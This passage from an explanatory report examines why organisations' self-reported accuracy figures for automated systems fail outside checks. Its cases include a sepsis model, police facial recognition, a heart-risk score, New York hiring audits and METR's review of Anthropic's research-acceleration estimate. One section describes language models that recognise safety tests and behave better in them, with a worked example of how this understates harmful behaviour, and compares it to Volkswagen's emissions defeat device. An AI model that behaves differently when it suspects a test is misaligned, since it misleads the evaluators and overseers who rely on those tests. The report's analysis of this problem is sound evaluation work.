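Later studies of the original version mostly agreed with Wong and colleagues. A 2023 study of nine hospitals in one network found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73, so no single figure could have been right for all of them. Another Michigan team reported in 2024 that the AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay and 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model did about as well as chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors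 ordered a blood culture.

A weak predictor can still help in the right setting. In a randomised trial published in 2022, doctors and pharmacists in an Ohio emergency department who saw the model's alerts gave antibiotics sooner than those who didn't. The trial measured how people responded to the alerts, which an AUC can't capture. A hospital that turns on the alerts without involving pharmacists shouldn't expect the same benefit.

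### Facial recognition in British policing

In 2019 Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex published a study of the Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition in London. Only eight of the 42 alerts they could assess were confirmed matches, while the police reported an error rate of about one in 1,000. Both figures can be correct, because the researchers divided by the number of alerts and the police divided by the number of faces scanned. The first figure is more relevant to someone an officer has just stopped, and the second to a shopper deciding whether to walk past the camera.

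South Wales Police lost the *Bridges* case partly because it had never checked its facial recognition software for bias. Afterwards, that force and the Metropolitan Police had the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, test their software. NPL put volunteers on a watchlist and had them walk past the cameras among the public. Its 2023 report gave results for different thresholds, which set how similar two faces must be before the system raises an alert.

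At a threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers. With 10,000 people on the watchlist, it produced about one false alert for every 6,000 passers-by, and NPL found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups. At lower thresholds, the system produced more false alerts, and these disproportionately affected Black people. The finding of no difference at 0.6 is weaker than it sounds, because the system made very few errors for NPL to compare.

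The Metropolitan Police's own figures have since been consistent with a low error rate. In the year to September 2025, the force reported scanning more than three million faces and receiving 2,077 alerts, ten of them false. That is about one false alert per 300,000 faces, and one per 200 alerts. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The force considered ten cases too few to show bias, which is reasonable, but nobody can calculate a false alert rate for each group without knowing how many people from each group were scanned, information that was also missing in *Bridges*.

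A different police system did much worse. When officers have a picture of an unknown suspect, they can search for the face in the Police National Database, which holds millions of custody photographs. NPL tested the algorithm behind these searches for the Home Office, the interior ministry, which published the results in December 2025. The testers searched for people who were not in the database, so any match was false. At one of the lower thresholds, the false match rates were:

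| People in the search image | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

At that setting, a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the database gave a false match about one time in ten, compared with one time in 2,500 for white people. An overall rate would have hidden most of this, and even the rate for Black people hides the difference between men and women.

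A higher threshold greatly reduces the disparity but also produces fewer possible matches. According to documents reported by *The Guardian*, police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered forces to use a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and police leaders reversed the order a month later.

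Some of the lost matches must have been real leads, so the complaint had merit. But the 56% also includes false matches, and without a count of those, neither side can tell how many real leads the higher threshold would lose. Police leaders defended the reversal as necessary for effective investigations and pointed out that trained officers check every match. The Home Office replied that it took the findings seriously and had bought a new algorithm, which independent testers had found to have no statistically significant bias.

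### A heart risk score that held up

British family doctors use a score called QRISK to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, for example when deciding whether to offer statins. *Predicting cardiovascular risk in England and Wales* (2008) presented a new version, QRISK2. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues built and tested it on the records of more than two million patients and compared it with a version of the Framingham score, an older American measure.

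Two Oxford statisticians, Collins and Altman (2010), tested QRISK2 on a separate database in *An independent and external validation of QRISK2 cardiovascular disease risk score*. It covered 1.58 million patients at 365 practices, 71,465 of whom had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. Both studies calculated how much of the variation in patients' outcomes each score explained:

| | Developers, 2008 | Outsiders, 2010 |
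|---|---|---|
| QRISK2, women | 43% | 40% |
| QRISK2, men | 38% | 33% |
| Framingham version, women | 39% | 34% |
| Framingham version, men | 35% | 29% |

QRISK2 and the older score both did slightly worse in the outside test, which suggests that the second set of patients was harder to predict, not that the developers had exaggerated. The developers' main claim was that QRISK2 did better than the older score, and its advantage grew slightly in the outside test.

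This result was more likely than in Epic's case because the patients came from the same country and the same kind of practice, the outcome was an event in the patient's record, and both studies used the same measure. That makes it a fairly easy test, and it doesn't show how well QRISK2 would work in, say, India.

The developers had little to dispute, and in 2014 the body that issues clinical guidance in England recommended QRISK2. Two years later, the UK's medicines regulator disclosed that one of the main record systems for family doctors had been calculating the score wrongly for some patients. Collins and Altman had tested the formula, but nobody had adequately tested the system supplier's copy of it. The supplier had to correct its calculator, and doctors had to review patients who might have received the wrong advice.

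### How fast is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, publishes risk reports under its own safety policy. One subject is how much AI speeds up the company's research, since models that help build better models could leave less time to discover dangers. The policy sets a threshold for this. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, Anthropic meets it when two conditions hold:

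- The company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

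Outsiders know about the private version because Anthropic showed it to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold by then, and that the report understated the acceleration. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

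The public statement may have been true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could still have assumed the figure was 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have known that the company thought it might be above 2.

METR also made its own estimate, with much more access than outsiders usually get. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited the evaluators in and that METR accepted no payment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The data they saw included training metrics, computing power by type of work, test scores for unreleased models and the company's own analyses of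 the speed-up, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

METR's access was limited. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models to test for itself. METR therefore checked Anthropic's analysis more than its measurements, and might not have noticed if the company had scored a model wrongly.

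The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate depends on several choices:

| Source of uncertainty | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| Uncertainty in the models' scores (95% interval) | 1.5 to 2.8 |
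| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR gives two possible explanations for the last figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly for a period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look bigger.

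Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The overall judgement rests partly on evidence the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

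This is much better than silent deletion, since readers know roughly what is missing. But they still can't check the 80% figure, which matters. Suppose progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be about 1.18 times the old rate, so AI has made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9/1.18). On these rough numbers, Anthropic's public statement would have been correct even in October. But its threshold is met if overall progress has doubled and AI is a plausible cause, and 1.9 is very close to double. The company and its critics could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether the report was misleading.

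Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. In a securities filing that same week, Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

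Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted material, thinks the published evidence shows that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The wording allows either observation or expectation as the basis. Expectations are much harder to check than observations, which an outside test can refute, so it would help if the company reported the two separately.

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports were more mixed than the November headlines might suggest. METR (2025) reviewed a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by AI models and judged its redactions justified on balance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 "generally clearly represented", but found that more analysis would help in some places.

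The review of Anthropic's February 2026 report was harsher. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. A staff survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests. A check of the conclusion alone would have missed the flaws in the report's evidence.

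### Sorting the causes

These cases show that an honestly reported figure can fail an outside test for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

| Cause | Example | What the organisation could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Different populations | The sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals | Results for each site |
| Different measures | Police counted errors per face scanned, researchers per alert | The counts, so readers can calculate both |
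| Chosen threshold | Possible matches fell from 56% to 14% of database searches | Results at several thresholds |
| Outdated version | Epic's original figures and the Michigan test both predate the 2022 overhaul | The version tested |
| Omitted evidence | Anthropic's public report left out how close to two its estimate was | The estimate with its range |
| Test recognition | A language model behaves better when it suspects a test | Results from real use |

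Language models are particularly hard to measure consistently because a model's score can vary significantly with how the tester words and arranges the prompt. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 68 papers on how developers report test results, identifies this as a recurring problem. If a developer shows the model several worked examples before each question and an outsider shows it none, they may get different scores from the same model on the same questions. Without the prompts, nobody can tell whether the outsider's lower score means that the developer exaggerated. Dhar and colleagues therefore want developers to publish the prompt setup next to every score.

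A newer problem is that language models can sometimes distinguish test cases from real ones, because test cases tend to be tidier or stranger. A formula such as QRISK2 can't do this. Since 2025, system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, have described models whose output during safety tests included remarks that they were probably being tested. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

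A small calculation shows how much this could distort a result. Suppose a model takes some harmful shortcut in 2% of tasks when it believes the task is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share $r$ of the tests, the measured rate is

$$\text{measured rate} = (1 - r) \times 2\%$$

With $r = 0.8$, testers measure 0.4%, a fifth of the true rate. A larger test would only estimate the wrong number more precisely. An outside evaluator who uses the same kind of artificial test would get the same low figure and appear to confirm the developer's result. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence when they use similar tests.

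Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, so testers can search for such remarks and compare the model's behaviour with and without them. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Calibration sampling avoids this problem because its cases come from real use.

### Error or concealment?

A gap between two figures doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead. Epic's range was wrong for Michigan, but its choice of outcome and timing could account for most of the difference. Developers can easily make such choices without seeing how much they raise the model's measured performance. The missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a "no" also looks like an ordinary mistake. After METR pointed out the problems, Anthropic planned to revise the report.

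Concealment depends on what the organisation knew and when, which accuracy figures alone can't establish. In a clear case from outside AI, Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and reduced its pollution only then. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. A language model that recognises tests can likewise perform better in the laboratory than in use, even if nobody designed it to. The developer's responsibility would then depend on whether it had noticed the difference and what it told users.

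The police database case falls somewhere between error and concealment. Nobody seems to have chosen the algorithm for its bias, but police leaders knew about the problem for over a year before the public did, and in that time they returned to the setting that made it worse. Anthropic's August report is harder to classify. The company can be criticised for leaving a relevant doubt out of the public version. But it also gave the private version to outside evaluators who were free to publish their disagreement, which an organisation trying to hide the doubt would be very unlikely to do.

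Famous failures can also make reported figures seem wrong more often than they are. Suppose outsiders check 100 reports and find serious problems in ten. If journals and newspapers cover eight of the ten failures but only nine of the 90 confirmations, someone who follows the news will see 17 cases, almost half of them failures, although the true share is 10%. Wong's study became famous partly because it contradicted the developer, while few people outside medicine have heard of Collins and Altman's.

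Selection can also work the other way. Anthropic invited METR, and the two police forces went to NPL themselves. An organisation that expects to fail has less reason to invite a check, and outsiders often can't test a system without the organisation's help. Unchecked reports could therefore be worse than checked ones, even if the news exaggerates how often reports fail checks.

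## Who should do the checking?

The people who run an automated decision system have its records and understand its rules, but they have an interest in a favourable result. Outsiders are more independent but usually see less. For routine calibration sampling, the best arrangement is probably for an outsider to choose the files, the organisation's staff to review them, the outsider to recheck some, and a regulator to have the power to demand the records and punish false reports. The people affected should have a say in which errors count.

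| Who checks | Access | Skill | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | All records and logs | Knows the rules and the cases | Low | Low per file |
| Government peer reviewers | Documents the department supplies, sometimes the model | Depends on whom the department picks | Partial | One to three months per review |
| Paid auditors | Whatever the law or contract provides | Varies, with no common licence | Partial, since the client usually picks and pays them | A fee, usually every year |
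| Regulators | Good if they can demand records | Often short of specialists | High | Public money |
| Affected communities | Usually very little | Know what the errors do to people | High | Participants' time and a team to organise it |

### Internal teams and peer reviewers

Only an internal team can check files every day at a reasonable cost, as IRCC's officers did for visitor visas. Insiders can also be candid, as Immigration New Zealand's quality team was when it published some poor results. But managers decide whether outsiders see the figures, and IRCC appears to have published no concurrence rate for its visitor-visa tool since the pilot.

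Canada adds outside reviewers for federal systems at impact Level II and above. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the department chooses at least one expert for systems at Levels II and III and at least two at Level IV. The experts normally need five years of relevant experience and can come from another government body, a university, a civil society group or a company.

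The reviewers first compare the answers in the AIA with the department's documents to confirm the impact level. If they find a discrepancy, they should not continue until the department has dealt with it. This makes it harder for a department to reach a lower level with mitigation points it hasn't earned. But if the mitigation discount lowers a system from Level II to Level I, the system needs no peer review, so no outsider has to check the points.

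Reviewers then assess the documents on fairness, privacy, security and the model, "without necessarily replicating the outputs", so a system can pass peer review without the reviewers running it. The review also takes place before launch, when there are no results from real use. Reviewers could still improve later calibration sampling a lot by examining the plan for it, including the sample size, the threshold and whether the check is blind.

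The guide is fairly strict about conflicts of interest. It treats payment and institutional ties as possible conflicts, and warns that departments reviewing each other's work may appear biased. However, reviewers must keep the process confidential, and the department can publish a summary instead of their full report. The department must consult them on the summary, but a reviewer who thinks it is too flattering has few ways to tell the public.

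The National Research Council's 2018 review of the visitor-visa tool has some of these strengths and weaknesses. The council is a scientific agency that doesn't process visas, so its reviewers were qualified to judge the method and had no direct stake in faster processing. They praised the decision-tree model for its transparency. IRCC deserves some credit for the review, because no directive required one in 2018. But one federal body was reviewing another, and IRCC has since updated the models and added a new one. The praise for the type of model may still apply, but it doesn't show how often the current versions are wrong.

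### Paid audits in New York

New York City relies on private auditors. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for racial and sex bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results on their website and notify candidates.

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

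Early evidence suggested that few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits in the autumn of 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Many of the employers had hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

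Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the employers with no audit were breaking the law, a situation they call "null compliance". The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

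The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But several auditors told another research team that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. One employer had removed a report with low ratios for two groups. Employers have reason to withhold such results, because a published low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination, while a missing report might have no consequences for them.

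A larger collection of audits gives a less favourable picture of the tools. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one audit contains ratios for many groups. They also show that some employers publish unfavourable results, so the audits aren't just advertising.

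The evidence was often poor. About 16% of the audit reports used "test data" instead of records from real hiring. The law allows this when there are too few real records. In some of these audits, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Even an audit of real records may include little or no data from the employer that publishes it, because employers can pool their data. The researchers also found it hard to compare a tool's results from 2023 and 2024, because the audits often omitted the tool's version number.

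### What one audit opinion covers

HackerRank sells programming tests to employers, and its software flags applicants who may have had outside help. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* (2024) gives the auditor's opinion of that software as "PASS" for bias testing, governance and risk assessment.

HackerRank, not BABL AI, tested the software. It ran the tests in May 2023, 14 months before BABL AI gave its opinion, on data from the previous winter. HackerRank didn't know the applicants' sex or race, so it inferred both from their names with open-source software. BABL AI inspected documents and samples of the data, interviewed employees and observed some of the analysis. Its opinion is that HackerRank's tests and results met BABL AI's criteria.

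The auditor, BABL AI, stresses that the inferred labels and limited data restrict its conclusions, that it does not certify the system as free of bias, and that it takes no position on whether Local Law 144 covers the tool. A job applicant who sees four passes in a row could easily miss these caveats.

The tests also don't measure whether flagged applicants had cheated, which is what an accused applicant would most want to know. HackerRank counted the share of each group that the software did not flag, which was 86% for Hispanic applicants, 84% for Asian, 77% for white and 76% for Black applicants. Software that flagged a fifth of all applicants at random would score very well, with impact ratios close to 1, while accusing many honest people. A calibration sample would show whether the flags were correct if experienced programmers reviewed recordings of flagged and unflagged applicants without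 knowing which was which.

Missing data adds more uncertainty. HackerRank left 1,053 applicants of unknown race out of the calculation by race. Gerchick and colleagues show how to calculate the most such gaps could matter. If $s$ of a group's $n$ known applicants had the good outcome and $x$ applicants are of unknown race, the group's true rate lies between two extremes:

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\leq\; \text{rate} \;\leq\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

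For HackerRank's Black applicants, $n$ is 1,070 and $s$ is about 815, so the rate could be anywhere from 38% to 88%. The rate for Hispanic applicants was 86%, so the impact ratio could be between 0.45 and 1.02. The extremes are very unlikely, because they assume that all the unknown applicants were Black and had the same outcome. The researchers calculated that 70% of the ratios in the audits they collected could be below 0.8 on this assumption, and 28% could be if the unknown applicants had the same racial and sex mix as the known ones.

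The results table on HackerRank's website, in the version last updated on 12 December 2024, also contains errors that readers can find by adding up the rows. It lists 807 Black men and 807 Black women with identical results, but only 1,070 Black applicants in total. Asian men and women add up to 1,621, although the total for Asian applicants is 1,184. White men and women add up to 1,100 out of 1,797, so somebody probably swapped the Asian and White labels. These look like copying mistakes, perhaps made after the audit, rather than an attempt to mislead. But the table still lacks the correct result for Black women, which it is supposed to report.

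### Regulators and their own samples

New York City's consumer and worker protection department is responsible for enforcing the city's AI hiring law. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

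City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. They mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the right department. Complaints were likely to be rare anyway, because applicants seldom know that software scored their application, let alone whether the law covers it.

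The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the department's new commissioner, additional money and staff, new research and analytics division, and early focus on algorithmic decisions. In August the Comptroller also criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they themselves use (City & State New York, 2026).

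The Comptroller's second look at 32 companies is a small example of what a regulator could do regularly. The American food benefits program has had such a system for decades. Each month, states review a random sample of their own decisions, and the US Department of Agriculture rechecks some of them. States with high error rates can owe the federal government money, so they have a reason to report low rates. The department published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016 because it could not trust the states' data. In 2017, Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million to settle allegations that a consultant's advice had biased their reviews. Federal rechecks were in place throughout, so rechecking isn't enough if state staff can rework a file before reporting the result.

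### Newer models of outside checking

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require developers of the most powerful AI models to get an independent audit every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the audit requirement is the most significant difference between SB 315 and the laws in California and New York.

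The auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, examine its internal controls and identify material deviations (Cooley 2026). Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The auditor can't have any financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, which can't depend on the result (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published.

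These rules address several of the problems in New York City. The law applies based on computing power and revenue, so an AI company can't decide that its model is exempt on the grounds that staff give its output little weight. The company also can't legally commission an audit and keep a bad result from the state.

The auditor checks compliance, and many of the requirements come from the developer's own safety framework. Developers must define their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company carefully follows a weak framework. The audit also doesn't have to include a sample of the model's real outputs, so a clean audit doesn't show that the model is rarely wrong.

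Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a broader kind of check. In their terms, an audit looks mainly at a finished system's outcomes and focuses on what is wrong with it. Assurance also covers how people designed, built and used the system, starts while they can still change it, and aims to help them improve it. The framework has four parts:

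- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage
- interview questions for everyone involved, from managers to the people affected
- a rubric that compares the system with good practice
- a template for the report and its recommendations

The researchers applied the framework to a large company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in auditing, assurance or AI governance. They report that it worked in both organisations and identified problems specific to each system.

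This evidence is encouraging but early. The people who designed the framework also ran both trials, and self-reported accuracy figures are hard to trust for the same reason. The six experts were outsiders, but they judged the framework without having applied it themselves. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that better processes cause better outcomes, and call for larger and longer studies. They also define a third party as someone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a colleague from another department might qualify without being independent in the usual sense.

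### Residents and San José's cameras

In 2023, San José's city council asked staff to evaluate whether object detection software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle that drove through one district, and companies used the images to train their software. It learned to detect potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people lived in.

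*The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes an impact assessment led by community organisations, which the city's digital privacy office worked on with Data & Society. Many residents wanted to know what the software was for, and feared that the city would use it to penalise homeless people instead of helping them find housing. Some also questioned whether the city was doing enough about high rents.

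While the assessment was under way, *The Guardian* ran a front-page story about the pilot. After the public reaction, the city shifted its focus from detecting tents and lived-in vehicles to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

Young and Kneese conclude that the newspaper was better than the assessment at getting the city to respond. Their conclusion is more credible because their own institute ran the assessment. Still, the assessment probably helped in a way the article couldn't, by giving the city an alternative use that residents wanted. Nobody can know whether the city would have made the same change without the publicity.

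City officials told the researchers that a public assessment could have addressed some of the concerns in the article. The researchers now recommend public sessions, direct reports to senior leaders and cooperation with journalists. They admit that working with journalists can conflict with the close partnership assessors often need to get access to a system.

A calibration sample could have shown how often the software mistook an empty van for somebody's home, but it would not have settled the dispute, because residents objected to the search itself. When a system's purpose is less controversial, the people it affects could improve a sample by telling the organisation which mistakes hurt them most. Applicants for a heating grant, for example, might care more about a wrong refusal in January than one in June.

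### Four objections to outside auditors

Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested ways to reduce this problem in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result is weaker than these measures, because developers still choose their auditors and can replace a strict one the next year.

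Auditors also lack agreed criteria. Illinois requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but BABL AI wrote in 2024 that no such standards existed for algorithms. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York's rules largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may not follow even a precise definition. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if auditors divide by the highest group's rate as the rules require, yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained a ratio above 1.

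A regulator could start before there is a complete standard by requiring every report to state the number of cases, the number of errors and who judged them. Licensing of auditors could follow. According to DLA Piper (2026), a draft federal bill would have the US government license and oversee the organisations that audit large AI developers.

Companies often object that an audit would expose trade secrets, which justifies controlling who sees the model but is a weak reason to refuse an audit. Gerchick and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors run any test they like through a remote connection, without seeing the model's parameters. Reviewing a calibration sample requires even less access, because reviewers need only the cases and the decisions. Secrecy is a bigger problem for people reading an audit report than for the auditors, as METR's heavily redacted review of Anthropic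 showed.

Finally, audits can turn into checklists. The HackerRank opinion gives one "PASS" for having a committee responsible for bias and another for documenting its work, which are easier to verify than whether the committee ever changed the product. But city officials in New York did worse when they ignored their own workbook, apparently missing 16 problems. Checklists are useful for catching omissions, but they become harmful when a long list of passes distracts from the one or two results that matter, so those results should appear first.

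### Repairs to self-reporting

Most organisations will keep checking their own systems because nobody else can afford to do it every month. Five changes would make their reports more trustworthy, and the city that uses software to decide heating grants could adopt all of them.

Before the year begins, the city gives an outside body its sample size, its definition of an error and the result that counts as a failure. This costs almost nothing and prevents the city from loosening the threshold afterwards. The city could still choose a lenient threshold at the start, so someone like Canada's peer reviewers should approve it before launch.

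An outside body draws the samples. At the end of each month, the city sends it a list of case numbers, without names. The outside body checks the length of the list against another record, such as the number of decision letters, and draws 300 cases at random. City staff review them and submit their verdicts. The outside body picks 50 of the 300 for an independent second review only after it has the verdicts, so that staff can't take extra care with those files.

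Even this small recheck is a strong deterrent. Suppose the sample contains nine wrong decisions and staff report all nine as correct. The chance that the outsider's 50 files include at least one of them is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{291}{50}}{\binom{300}{50}} \approx 81\%$$

One disagreement doesn't prove dishonesty, since careful reviewers also make mistakes. But it gives the outsider a reason to check the other 250 files.

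**Tamper-evident logs.** Software can calculate a short code, called a hash, from any record, and the code changes completely if anyone alters the record. In a tamper-evident log, each hash also depends on the one before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the record of decision $i$, $h_i$ is its hash and $H$ is the hash function. If someone edits a refusal from 3 March, every later hash changes too. The city could recalculate the whole chain to hide the edit, so it has to send the latest hash to the outsider every evening. An auditor can then detect any change to an older record.

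This would have exposed the bulk alterations that one respondent described to Chappidi and colleagues, if the original records had been in such a log. It can't detect a record that was false from the start or a decision that nobody logged. The outsider's comparison with the number of letters helps reveal decisions missing from the log.

A city that publishes only its best monthly check, and not the failed ones, can make a bad tool look acceptable. Suppose the city's tool is wrong 2% of the time, twice the documented limit. A sample of 300 still has about a 15% chance of containing three errors or fewer, which would put the measured error rate at or below the 1% limit. Over four monthly samples, the chance of at least one such result is about 47%.

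The solution is to register each check before it starts and publish the result, whatever the outcome, under the same number. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register for bias audits and a duty to keep old audits online, after they found new audits posted at the same web addresses as old ones. A register would also expose auditors who never fail anyone. The researchers found no published "fail" from one auditor that gives pass-or-fail verdicts, and BABL AI says its procedure is to draft a report if the client passes.

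Penalties for false statements work only if someone is likely to discover the violation. New York City's Local Law 144 allows fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. If the city catches one violation in 17, as its review of the 32 companies suggests, the expected fine is at most about $32,000 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, so an employer with a bad impact ratio may save money by breaking the law.

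Higher fines would help, but the law should also reduce the legal risk employers face when they report honestly. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered employers a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for what they disclose in a required audit. Complete protection would be unfair to applicants who suffered discrimination. A narrower version could give an employer a few months to correct a problem it has reported itself, while applicants keep their right to compensation. Employers that hide or falsify a result would get no grace period.
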